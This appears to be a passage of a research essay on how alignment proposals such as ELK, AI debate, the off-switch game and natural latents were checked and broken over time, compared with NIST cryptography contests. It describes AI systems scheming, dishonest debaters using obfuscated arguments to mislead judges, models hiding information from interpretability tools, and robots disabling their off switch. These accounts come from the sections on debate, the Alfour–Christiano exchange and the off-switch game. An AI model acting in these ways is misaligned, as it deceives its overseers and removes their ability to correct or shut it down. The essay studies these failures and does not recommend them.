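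Wentworth thinks that people get the opposite intuition from NP, a class of problems, such as guessing a password, whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that many of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. But NP is defined by easy checking, so we can infer little from them about problems outside the class.

Critics replied in the comments that nobody has to accept a program that is hard to check. If people ask for a program that halts and get a baffling one, they can ask for a proof that it halts, or for another program that obviously does. Leike would treat AI-written code the same way. He would reject code that relies on a number being prime if the system can't give any evidence that it is, even though the system might be right.

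Sending back whatever reviewers can't check works as long as there is an acceptable version that they can check. Many programs obviously halt, but nobody knows whether obviously sound alignment methods exist. Bowkis and colleagues think that a solution for very capable systems may rely on arguments that people can't follow. If so, reviewers who sent back everything they couldn't check would reject the sound methods too, and their false-alarm rate would be very high. Sending work back also wouldn't help with a proposal that looks obviously sound but isn't.

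The two sides came closest to agreeing on software security. One critic conceded that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to check everywhere. But a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. The critic had looked at entries to a contest for harmless-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks when shown them.

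Another commenter didn't see how this would be enough. An AI system could report a flaw, people could fix it, and the system could report another, but people would eventually have to trust a report that no flaws were left.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that his main disagreement with Christiano is over whether solutions are generally easy to verify. When he assumes they are, most of his other views on AI come to resemble Christiano's, including the view that people can safely delegate work they couldn't do themselves.

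### What a counterexample proves

Another commenter suggested that the two sides were defending different claims, both probably true. One is that it's harder to show that something works for all inputs than for a single input. The other is that it's harder to find a telling example than to confirm that an example is telling.

Under the worst-case standard, a sound alignment method gives a good result in every plausible world, so a counterexample only has to describe one plausible world where the method fails. Once the breaker has described that world, other people can go through the training step by step and check whether a dishonest reporter would score as well as an honest one, without needing the imagination it took to find the counterexample.

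No single world can show that a method is sound. If a method does well in every world in the set *S* that the breakers considered, they know only that it works in *S*. That set includes only the worlds they thought of, and nobody has a list of *W* to compare it with. A proof could cover every world, but it would need assumptions about which worlds are plausible, and people would have to judge those assumptions by argument too.

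Breaking proposals gives the field feedback, because a valid counterexample rules out a method and a deep one rules out a whole family of methods. But somebody who had memorised ARC's published counterexamples could probably break most entries to a similar contest within minutes, and would still approve any proposal whose flaw wasn't on the list. Their speed would reflect how well they knew *S*, without indicating how much of *W* was covered by *S*.

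### Whether the field gets any other feedback

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argued in 2022 that the field couldn't recognise real progress if somebody made it, so another billion dollars would buy mostly noise. He says that he himself can immediately see gaping holes in every existing plan. He considers the ability to notice such holes without prompting essential and very rare, and he doesn't think people acquire it by reading his arguments and agreeing with them.

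If Yudkowsky is right, a growing number of accepted counterexamples might only mean that more people can follow objections that a few people thought of. To rule this out, a log would have to record who could find the flaws without help. But Yudkowsky's own record has the same limitation as anyone else's, because a critic who rejects every plan will be right about all the flawed ones even if he could not recognise a sound one.

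In December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture debated a related point with Christiano in writing. Alfour said that people are bad at dividing abstract ideas such as intelligence into parts they can study, and that psychology, sociology and philosophy show they are also bad at getting feedback on such ideas and agreeing about them. He concluded that funders couldn't tell which alignment work was valuable, so he expected their money to do little good.

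Christiano thought that researchers could get much more feedback than this. They could almost certainly reproduce reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring, and measure whether a remedy worked. If models do turn out to pretend to be aligned until they have an opportunity to act otherwise, he thought it more likely than not that researchers could study that in the laboratory too. He added that most proposals depend on something testable. For example, if a method requires people to understand a model's internal workings, researchers can test whether people can do this with a model that isn't dangerous. They can also test whether a model can tell test cases from real ones, if a method requires that it can't.

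Alfour expected methods that had passed such tests to fail in the real world. A deployed system might start keeping important information in notes on the internet, where tools for examining its internal workings wouldn't find it. Christiano asked why this would happen only around the time of a catastrophe, since researchers could otherwise study it in advance. Alfour answered that he expected changes of this kind to cause catastrophes and to come too late to leave time for study, but neither he nor Christiano had evidence about the timing.

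Christiano's tests would provide an outside check on breakers. If breakers predict that part of a proposal will fail, and an experiment later confirms it, they have shown that they can do more than persuade each other. But this check covers only the parts that people can test, and a breaker who does well on those may do badly on the rest. Yudkowsky similarly doubts that scientists who excelled in fields with quick feedback would do equally well without it.

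### Carlsmith's middle position

Carlsmith partly agrees with both sides. He distinguishes conceptual research from two other kinds of work. People can judge the first just by checking whether a number has improved. The second, which he calls normal science, relies on experiments and mathematics, and he thinks people have a good record of judging it. He counts most experimental alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about it. He is more worried about conceptual research, and in a later essay, *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, he still holds that alignment may require a lot of it.

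A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The commenter had found very different figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, and imagined a researcher trying to make sense of them without any conceptual work. Carlsmith agreed that experiments need interpreting, but said that scientists can keep checking their interpretations against new data. He named this kind of feedback and formal methods as among the most important things that make work easier to verify, so his distinction between normal science and conceptual research is one of degree.

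He also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. If a suspect called Bob gives a detective a detailed, consistent alibi, the detective may believe it partly because Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. A breaker who attacks a proposal on paper judges only the work. If the proposal survives, the strength of that evidence depends partly on whether its builder was trying to hide a flaw from the breakers, and how good the builder was at hiding flaws.

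Carlsmith observes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the big questions. If alignment researchers are similar, they could get faster at finding objections everyone respects and still be unable to agree that any proposal is sound.

### How easily people can confirm a break

The optimists' argument depends on flaws being easy to confirm once someone points them out. If Alice claims that a software system is vulnerable and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in. Nobody can demonstrate a counterexample to an ELK proposal this way, so other people have to judge whether the world it describes is plausible and whether training would produce the dishonest reporter. Shah couldn't reproduce Christiano's judgements of plausibility, and in at least one case ARC and an entrant never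 agreed on whether a proposal was broken.

In the comments on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a commenter who agreed with the post cited jury trials as evidence that people often can't confirm a mistake even when a lawyer points it out. Another replied that juries might be unreliable because they misunderstand or ignore the legal criteria. Nobody in the exchange cited a study that separated these explanations, so the example doesn't settle much.

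Wentworth's defender also argued that flaws that are hard to confirm would mostly go unnoticed, so people who have never seen one shouldn't conclude that such flaws are rare. To use invented numbers, if ten existed and someone had a 2% chance of noticing each, they would have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of noticing none. Noticing none would therefore be only weak evidence that none existed.

A critic proposed a better test, looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then 10 hours, then 100. A contest could do this by giving finished counterexamples to judges who hadn't seen them and recording how long each took to reach a verdict. If judges took only minutes on even the deepest counterexamples, and agreed with each other, the optimists would be right on this point. If judges took nearly as long as the breakers had taken to find the flaws, refuting a proposal would have lost most of its advantage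 over certifying one.

### Flaws that aren't in any one step

A counterexample is easiest to find and explain when a proposal goes wrong at a particular step. Some methods of supervising AI systems rely on this. In debate, for instance, two AI systems can narrow their disagreement to one important step, which a person then judges.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a kind of error that this could miss. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty, but all ten assume the same theory of how such systems behave. To use invented numbers, if each paper had a separate 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be one in ten billion. If they could be misleading only because the shared theory was false, and the theory had a 10% chance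 of being false, the chance that all ten were misleading would be 10%. A reviewer who checked the papers one by one would find nothing to correct. Bowkis and colleagues add that a whole group of papers can depend on each other in this way even if no two of them are correlated.

Conceptual proposals can share a flawed framing too. In its contest rules, ARC deliberately set aside the possibility that a reporter might itself search for ways to raise its score, so a proposal could have survived every allowed counterexample and still failed in this way. If everyone involved had also shared a mistaken assumption without noticing, the contest record would not have revealed it.

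The usefulness of any measure of speed or depth depends heavily on how many flaws are in a proposal's framing rather than in particular steps. Breakers who get faster at finding errors in particular steps are dealing with most of the problem if most flaws are of that kind. But if many flaws are in the framing, breakers could become very fast at this while the field went on trusting methods that don't work.

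### When a shared blind spot would show

Yudkowsky gives the example of a person in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner. They couldn't tell from it why the air would come out cold, because the machine uses physics they don't know. They would have the same trouble with a harmful design. If all breakers similarly lack some concept, proposals whose flaws depend on it will survive the contest, and the breakers won't be able to tell them from sound ones.

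The record would change only when somebody acquired the missing concept and used it to find a new kind of counterexample to a proposal that had survived for years. Several such discoveries would show that the field had improved, and also that it had put too much trust in proposals that had survived earlier. If there were none, either the field had no such blind spot or nobody had noticed it yet.

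Researchers could deliberately create a blind spot to test whether groups that find flaws faster are also better at recognising sound proposals. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, and using the experts' verdicts as the correct answers. Contest organisers could give several groups of non-experts the same proposals from a specialised field, then record how quickly each group found the flaws it caught and how many proposals it passed that the experts rejected. If the faster groups also passed fewer flawed proposals, without rejecting more sound ones, speed would be some evidence of an ability to recognise sound work. If there was no such relation, a falling time to break alignment proposals would be very little evidence of that ability.

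### What would change their minds

Leike suggests a test of his own view when he asks whether it should count against him if reviewers agreed no better than chance. Two panels could separately judge the same set of conceptual proposals. If their verdicts matched no more often than random ones would, his argument from NeurIPS wouldn't carry over to such proposals. High agreement would be weaker evidence for his view than low agreement would be against it, because the panels might share a blind spot.

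The critics of Wentworth's post asked for software vulnerabilities that people struggle to recognise even when somebody points them out. Finding many of these, or of their equivalents in alignment, should make the critics less optimistic. For Wentworth's side, the relevant evidence concerns flaws that somebody has tried to hide. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team looks for them with AI assistance. If the second team caught almost all of the errors, including types it had never seen before, that would weaken the case that verification fails against an opponent.

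Alfour and Christiano could learn something from giving current models long-term memory and internet access, then checking whether tools for examining the models' internal workings still find what they found before. If the tools failed while the models were still harmless, researchers could study the failure, as Christiano expects. That wouldn't fully answer Alfour, whose argument is about changes that come too late for such study. Any experiment on weak systems would be less likely to persuade Yudkowsky, since he expects many of the problems to appear only in dangerous ones.

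Carlsmith treats how well people can learn to judge conceptual work as an open question. He suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who can't detect them, and testing whether AI assistance helps. He also proposes withholding recent string theory results from an AI system and testing whether physicists from other areas could use the system to reproduce them. The second test would require the physicists to recognise a correct answer that they couldn't have judged alone, which isn't necessary for finding planted mistakes.

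## Proposals followed over several years

Researchers have broken and repaired a few proposals more than once, and dated papers and posts record most of the steps. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, has the longest such record.

### Debate and the argument with a hidden mistake

When Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in May 2018, they supported it with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In a debate, one debater splits a hard claim into smaller ones, the other picks the one it thinks is false, and they repeat this until the judge can check what is left. According to the result, a judge with modest computing power can settle far harder questions this way than it could alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example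 of a large change to a program. A debater acting as code reviewer narrows the dispute to which version of a library the program uses, and the judge looks that up without reading the rest.

The 2018 result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false part of an argument. In December 2020, *Debate update* reported on experiments in which people played both debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and designed a remedy for most of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous claim and decide later what it had meant. The remedy lets the opponent question a copy of the debater that was saved when it made the claim and doesn't know how the debate continued.

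They had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*. For example, the debaters might disagree about whether a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes.

1. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors.
2. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor.
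3. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. To find out which, it would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.
4. It guesses a range, with a one in ten chance of being right, and the dishonest debater divides that range into ten more.

After six rounds, the honest debater has a one in a million chance of having chosen the flawed part of the argument every time, so the judge almost always ends up checking a true claim. The honest debater can insist that the argument contains a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound proof.

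Barnes and Christiano didn't expect prime numbers to defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. They were more worried about physics problems, where they thought a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they had studied. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, about half the subclaims will be false, and the debater doesn't need to know which. Judges couldn't reject all long arguments, because honest ones were long too. One honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 steps with only one branch complete.

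Christiano, who reported this flaw with Barnes, had helped to propose debate. They say that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. Barnes and Christiano added that dishonest debaters could often create the problem in ordinary language, in a way that was hard to tell from honest play. The time to break was therefore two years and seven months if counted to their report, or very little if counted to when the general problem was first raised. The break was deep, because Barnes and Christiano thought it might limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

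### Two repairs to debate

The first repair came almost three years later, in November 2023, when Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published *doubly-efficient debate*. A debater has to write out its whole argument in steps a person could judge, rather than splitting claims. An honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent. In the programming example, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of code works.

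*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer through a short computation when the argument a person could judge is too long for the system ever to produce. In an invented example, if the number of steps in the argument is the cube of the number in the computation, a computation of 1,000 steps becomes an argument of a billion. Splitting claims was meant to avoid this by letting debaters explore a small part of the long argument.

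The second repair, *prover–estimator debate*, came in June 2025 and returns to splitting claims. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim and marks its probability as too high or too low. If the direction is right, the prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error.

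Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will most likely choose a true subclaim, where the estimator is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the mistake again in the next round, the error falls to 1 point at most, so obfuscation gains the prover very little.

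Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't, on average, tell from the truth. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the extra amount includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so provers have to split claims into very few parts at a time.

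The repair also assumes that honest arguments are *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. If each favourable study has a 1/4 probability of being wrong, the conclusion can therefore be certain to change, so *ρ* is 4.

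By the same calculation, an argument that needs all of its 100 steps has a *ρ* of 100, because if exactly one step is always wrong, a 1% doubt about each step is enough to make the whole argument fail. The prover could repeatedly split the argument in half, which lowers *ρ* to 2 but takes about seven levels of splitting. For *d* levels, the theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), or 1/256 here. The estimator needs more computing power to be accurate enough for such a small reward to be meaningful.

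If an honest prover can't find a stable way to split its argument, it loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this rule because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of that kind. As with the breakers discussed earlier, they accept a higher false-alarm rate so that fewer flawed arguments get through. There could be many false alarms, since Barnes and Christiano had found that honest arguments about physics also tended to depend on many steps all being right.

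The second repair also had a flaw. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now the paper's last three authors. The corrected version is dated 23 July 2026, so the error lasted at most 13 months.

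Future breakers could still attack two assumptions. One is that the AI system can correctly answer every subclaim in at least one way of splitting the problem. Barnes and Christiano doubted this in 2020, because an expert's confidence often comes from experience that no chain of simple steps reproduces. The other is that training will find a good estimator, since the theorem shows only that one exists. Developers could at least detect that training hadn't worked, because the prover's average reward would be low.

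### A reason to leave the off switch alone

A separate line of work concerns why a capable AI system would let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in *The Off-Switch Game* (November 2016) that the system should be uncertain about what people want. In their game, a robot can act at once without human oversight, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

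Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. It expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 if it acts at once, and 0 if it switches itself off. If it waits, and the person knows whether the plan is good, the person allows it only when it is, so the robot expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. Because waiting has the highest expected value, the robot's own goal gives it a reason to leave the switch alone.

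That reason weakens if people make mistakes. In the same example, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* if the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, so the robot does better by ignoring a person who is wrong more than 40% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the original result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

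In September 2017, ten months after the original paper, Ryan Carey challenged the assumption behind it. The robot defers because it thinks the person's decision will tell it something about the value of its plan. If programmers have given it a faulty picture of what people might want, it may expect to learn nothing from that decision. In the example above, a robot that is wrongly certain its plan is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting. If it also expects people to press the switch by mistake 1% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.9, so it disables the switch.

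In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked this out in a small game. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a robot learns a person's goals while helping them.) In 5% of cases, a faulty reward function leads the system to an outcome worth −50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown option doesn't change this, because the system has no incentive to obey a shutdown command. If programmers hard-code the system to shut down on command, some human policies have a positive expected value.

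Carey did not work on the original paper, and his counterexample defeats every design that relies only on the system's uncertainty being accurate. Hard-coding deference is less demanding, since programmers have to get one small component right instead of a full model of human preferences. But it gives up the original idea that the system would have its own incentive to defer.

Another assumption of the first game, that the person sees everything relevant to the decision, lasted much longer, although a very capable system might know a lot that its overseers don't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber and colleagues gave each player private information and found that a robot helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off. The paper appeared eight years after the original, and Stuart Russell co-wrote both.

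*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responded eight months later. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown. The paper gives the system separate rewards for safe behaviour instead of expecting deference to follow from uncertainty, and proves that a small set of these rewards is enough for a working off switch in an adapted version of the new game. The switch counts as working if the system ends up off whenever it waits and the person replies "off". The guarantee depends on developers successfully training these rewards into a real system, so in this respect the repair moves the problem Carey described to training.

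At least one objection has no date in the record. Garber and colleagues cite a page on the website Arbital about "fully updated deference", the worry that a system will stop deferring to people once it has learned all it can from them. The page is undated, so nobody could calculate a time to break from it alone.

### Natural latents and a proof that failed

The concept mismatch in ELK arises because an AI system and a person may describe the same world with different variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when translation between the two sets of variables is guaranteed. They consider two agents that make identical predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents, and look for conditions under which one agent's latents must be a function of the other's.

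A reader of their work suggested an example that one of them approved. The temperature affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. Once the temperature is known, the mirror reveals almost nothing more about the skin. And once either of them is known, the other adds almost nothing about the temperature. For observations *X* and *Y* and a latent *Λ*, the three conditions are:

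*I(X;Y|Λ) ≈ 0, I(Λ;Y|X) ≈ 0, I(Λ;X|Y) ≈ 0*

Here *I(A;B|C)* is the information that *A* and *B* share when *C* is known. A latent that meets these conditions is *stochastic*, because the mirror may still leave the exact temperature uncertain. For a latent to be *deterministic*, either observation alone must also almost fix its value. In the example, a deterministic latent might be whether it is cold enough for fog.

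Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one that is nearly as good also exists. On 21 April 2025, they offered $500 for a proof, and on 6 May they offered another prize for a related problem. After working on the proof for most of four months, they published it on 22 August in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They said they expected basically all their later work on the subject to build on it. According to *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, they claimed the first bounty themselves.

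The proof relied on a result in their earlier post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The post replaces a latent with one drawn at random, using only what one of the observations reveals about the original. By construction, the replacement meets one of the conditions perfectly. According to the theorem, its error on another condition would be at most nine times the sum of the original errors.

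To prove this, Wentworth and Lorell shrank all the errors until they were tiny, then used an approximation that is accurate for small differences. Two readers, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, noticed that this shrinks the probabilities by the same factor as the differences between them. Suppose two distributions give an event probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04. Shrinking both by a factor of 1,000 makes the difference negligible, but one is still four times the other, and the approximation works only when their ratio is close to 1.

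Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, with an error more than ten times the largest of the original errors. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it until that ratio had no limit. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they say they began studying the proof to gain experience. They found the flaw after about 20 hours and took several more days to understand and verify it.

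Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical tests and had attributed them to rounding errors. One of the people who found the counterexample assumed the same at first and spent a day looking for a bug in his code. Four people had the evidence before they believed it, even in mathematics, where a counterexample is a list of numbers that anyone can check.

### How much the failed proof took with it

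The authors accepted that the flaw was real around mid-October, soon after checking the finders' code and about two months after publishing the proof. While still investigating, they estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

They then tried several repairs in public. In one, they worked with a large language model to prove that forcing a latent to meet the second and third conditions in turn adds no more error than forcing each separately. On 31 October, Lorell published a version of the resampling theorem that holds under a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The original measure compares one distribution directly with another, and can become enormous when the second gives a very low probability to something likely under the first. The new one compares each distribution with their average, which prevents this. Under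 this measure, each of the replacement's errors is at most five times the sum of the original three. The repair depends on this being an appropriate measure of error, and Wentworth and Lorell weren't sure it was.

Harwood and Gillen tried to prove the main conjecture with the original measure. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one, so they thought the conjecture was true. They hoped to show that when three very simple deterministic latents (a constant, a copy of *X* and a copy of *Y*) all do badly, every stochastic latent must do badly too.

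A commenter ruled out this approach with a short counterexample. Let *X* and *Y* be strings of 20 random bits that share their first ten and are otherwise unrelated. The ten shared bits are a latent with no error, while each of the simple latents has an error of ten bits. The pair accepted the counterexample. They had no promising idea for a general proof, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two.

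After seven months, on 11 August 2026, Lorell published a new proof of the conjecture. He had produced it by experimenting for about a month with language models and Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The new proof keeps the original measure of error and avoids the failed step, but its guarantee is much weaker. The deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic one's, compared with nine times in the old proof. Other people, also using AI systems, soon reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is near 2.

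Lorell doesn't offer an easily readable version of the proof, so readers have to trust Lean on the steps and check that the statement it verified is the one they care about. One reader had already written his own formal statement of the conjecture without AI help, and he confirmed that the new proof also establishes his version.

In October 2025, a grader could reasonably have rated this break as deep, since the researchers who developed the theory thought the break had probably destroyed much of it. Ten months later it looked shallow, because it had invalidated one step of one proof and the conjecture was true, so a log that recorded only the first grade would have been wrong.

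### What ARC did after the prize

ELK never had a break of this kind, because no proposal for it lasted long enough to become the accepted solution. In the ELK report, published in December 2021, ARC hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. By November 2022, ARC had turned to a different problem. In "Formalizing the presumption of independence", Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked how to make *heuristic arguments* precise. Such an argument gives a best estimate based on what people have noticed so far, and changes when someone points out something new.

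Suppose a system causes a disaster only if two safeguards fail together, and each fails once in 1,000 cases. If we have no reason to think the failures are connected, the natural estimate for both failing is one in a million. If someone shows that both safeguards depend on the same sensor, the estimate has to rise. People often reason this way, but nobody had general rules for it that a computer could apply to a neural network.

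In ELK, the camera can show a diamond because the diamond is there, as it is in training, or for another reason, such as a faked image. A system that could explain why the predictor forecasts a diamond in training could raise an alarm when the same forecast came about in a different way. This would require a good way to find explanations and to decide when two of them differ. It wouldn't require a reporter that translates the predictor's concepts, so it would avoid the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator.

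*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the later programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC wants to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and to train the model to lower that estimate. The tool for checking that outputs look good "for the right reasons" is the part closest to ELK, and ARC lists it as optional.

ARC has also changed how it measures progress. Its researchers used to ask whether a breaker could describe a plausible failure, and they now compare estimates from a model's structure with estimates from running the model many times. ARC reports fairly general methods that compete with such sampling on several mathematical problems, all of which involve estimating the average of random products. A researcher who first worked there as an intern in 2022 writes that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen. That is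 an insider's impression, but the comparison with sampling gives ARC a kind of feedback that the ELK contest did not provide.

Christiano is back at ARC as executive director and leads this work. Nobody has published a solution to ELK that the field accepts, and the 2026 impossibility theorem doesn't rule one out. ARC's change of direction doesn't count as a break at any depth, because no breaker showed that the problem was unsolvable.

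### The intervals together

The table shows the time from the publication of a proposal or theorem to the first clear public report of the flaw. The depth grades use the scale introduced earlier.

| What people proposed | Flaw | Interval | Who found it | Depth | Repair and what it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game, November 2016 | Wrong model of human preferences, September 2017 | 10 months | An outsider | Family | Hard-coded shutdown, 2017: one component works as intended |
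| Off-switch game, November 2016 | Private information, November 2024 | 8 years | A team including one original author | Version | Separate safety rewards, July 2025: developers can train them in |
| Debate, May 2018 | Obfuscated arguments, December 2020 | 2 years 7 months | A team including one original author | Family | Full arguments, November 2023: debaters can write them out. Prover–estimator debate, June 2025: honest arguments are stable |
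| ELK, December 2021 | None that rules out a solution | Still open | – | – | – |
| Prover–estimator debate, June 2025 | Wrong definition of stability, by July 2026 | 13 months at most | Researchers who are now co-authors | Version | New definition: doubts about single subclaims are what matter |
| Resampling theorem, August 2025 | Invalid approximation, October 2025 | About 2 months | Two outsiders | Version | New error measure, October 2025: the measure is appropriate. The conjecture it supported has had a separate proof since August 2026 |

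The table doesn't establish that flaws are being found faster. Both flaws in work from 2025 came to light within 13 months, while two of the three earlier ones took years, but any flaws in the 2025 work that take years to find can't be in the table yet.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. This section includes these proposals because people kept working on them for years and recorded what happened. Famous proposals attract more readers, so their flaws are found sooner than those of equally bad proposals that nobody studied. Two of the flaws were found by teams that included an author of the original, who had an unusual reason to keep looking. Any of these papers may also contain mistakes that nobody has found and that are therefore missing from the table. Fixing this would require a list of proposals, including obscure ones, chosen before anyone knew what would happen to them, rather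 than more famous cases.

Even the existing intervals are hard to compare. The 20 hours Harwood and Gillen spent are the only working time recorded in the table. The debate interval is close to zero if Irving's early warning counts as the break. The entries also range from an error in a single definition to a problem that has shaped research on debate for more than five years.

There is some sign that breaks became more formal, but this reflects how formal the proposals were. Carey gave a worked game with exact payoffs in 2017 because the off-switch paper was already a mathematical model. Barnes and Christiano's break in 2020 was much less formal. It relied on experience with human debaters and on the fact that no one could see a way to tell two kinds of argument apart. By 2025, debate had been developed into a set of theorems, and the next flaw found in it was a mistaken definition.

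Formal breaks were easier to agree on. Wentworth and Lorell accepted theirs after running some code, whereas ARC and one ELK entrant never agreed on whether a proposal was broken. But the formal breaks didn't rule out more than the informal ones. The counterexample to the resampling theorem was beyond dispute, but it didn't refute the conjecture. The informal counterexample from 2020 still determines what a new debate protocol has to achieve. No theorem so far establishes how many of the arguments people care about are stable enough for the latest protocol to accept.

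## Fields with longer records of breaking proposals

Unlike the alignment cases, cryptography has a long list of designs that were fixed before anyone knew which would fail. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for encryption and signature methods that could withstand quantum computers. It accepted 69 submissions in December 2017 and published them all. It then spent several years choosing among them while anyone could attack them.

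### How many of the 69 fell

Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who had worked on several of the submissions, counted how many had been broken in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023). He treats a submission as broken if its smallest proposed version is known to be easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher. By that definition, attackers had broken 33 of the 69 submissions (48%). They broke 21 in the first round, which ended in January 2019, and 12 of the remaining 48 after that.

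The first round lasted about 13 months, so attackers broke nearly 3% of the surviving designs each month. Over the next four years or so, the rate was about 0.6% a month. Surviving the first year was therefore evidence in a design's favour, but a quarter of the designs that survived it were later broken.

NIST announced its choices before most of these later breaks, so the breaks also test its judgement. Of the submissions it selected for the second round, 36% have since turned out to be breakable, compared with 25% of all the submissions that nobody had broken in the first round. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that NIST chose badly, because attackers get more credit for breaking a leading candidate than a rejected one, and so probably found a larger share of the flaws in NIST's choices. This uneven attention makes the failure rates hard to interpret, even with a complete list of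 designs and dates.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005, and it later became one of NIST's three finalists for digital signatures. To forge a signature, an attacker has to solve a system of quadratic equations. The owner of the key can solve it easily because they know a structure hidden in the equations. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), Ward Beullens recovered a key for the lowest security level in 53 hours on average. Rainbow had remained unbroken for 17 years, although Beullens had already lowered the estimates of its security in 2020.

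Five months later, an attack broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key over a public channel. SIKE was based on SIDH, a protocol from 2011. NIST had advanced SIKE to the fourth round of the competition on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), a post on NIST's discussion forum, drew attention to a paper describing the attack.

In SIDH, each person starts from a public elliptic curve, a type of equation, takes a secret walk through a network of related curves, and publishes the curve where the walk ends. To let the two walks combine into one shared secret, each person also publishes where their walk sends certain agreed points. Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, used these points to reconstruct the walk.

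Their attack guesses a small part of the key and tests the guess with a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997. A long chain of calculations ends in a pair of elliptic curves if the guess is right, and almost never does otherwise. The attacker can therefore find the key a digit at a time. In the largest version of SIKE, the key has 239 digits in base 3, which allows about 10¹¹⁴ keys. The program found a key in 20 hours and 37 minutes on a single processor core. It spent about 14 of those hours on the first six digits, which it had to guess together. The whole attack took about 62 minutes on the version at NIST's lowest security level.

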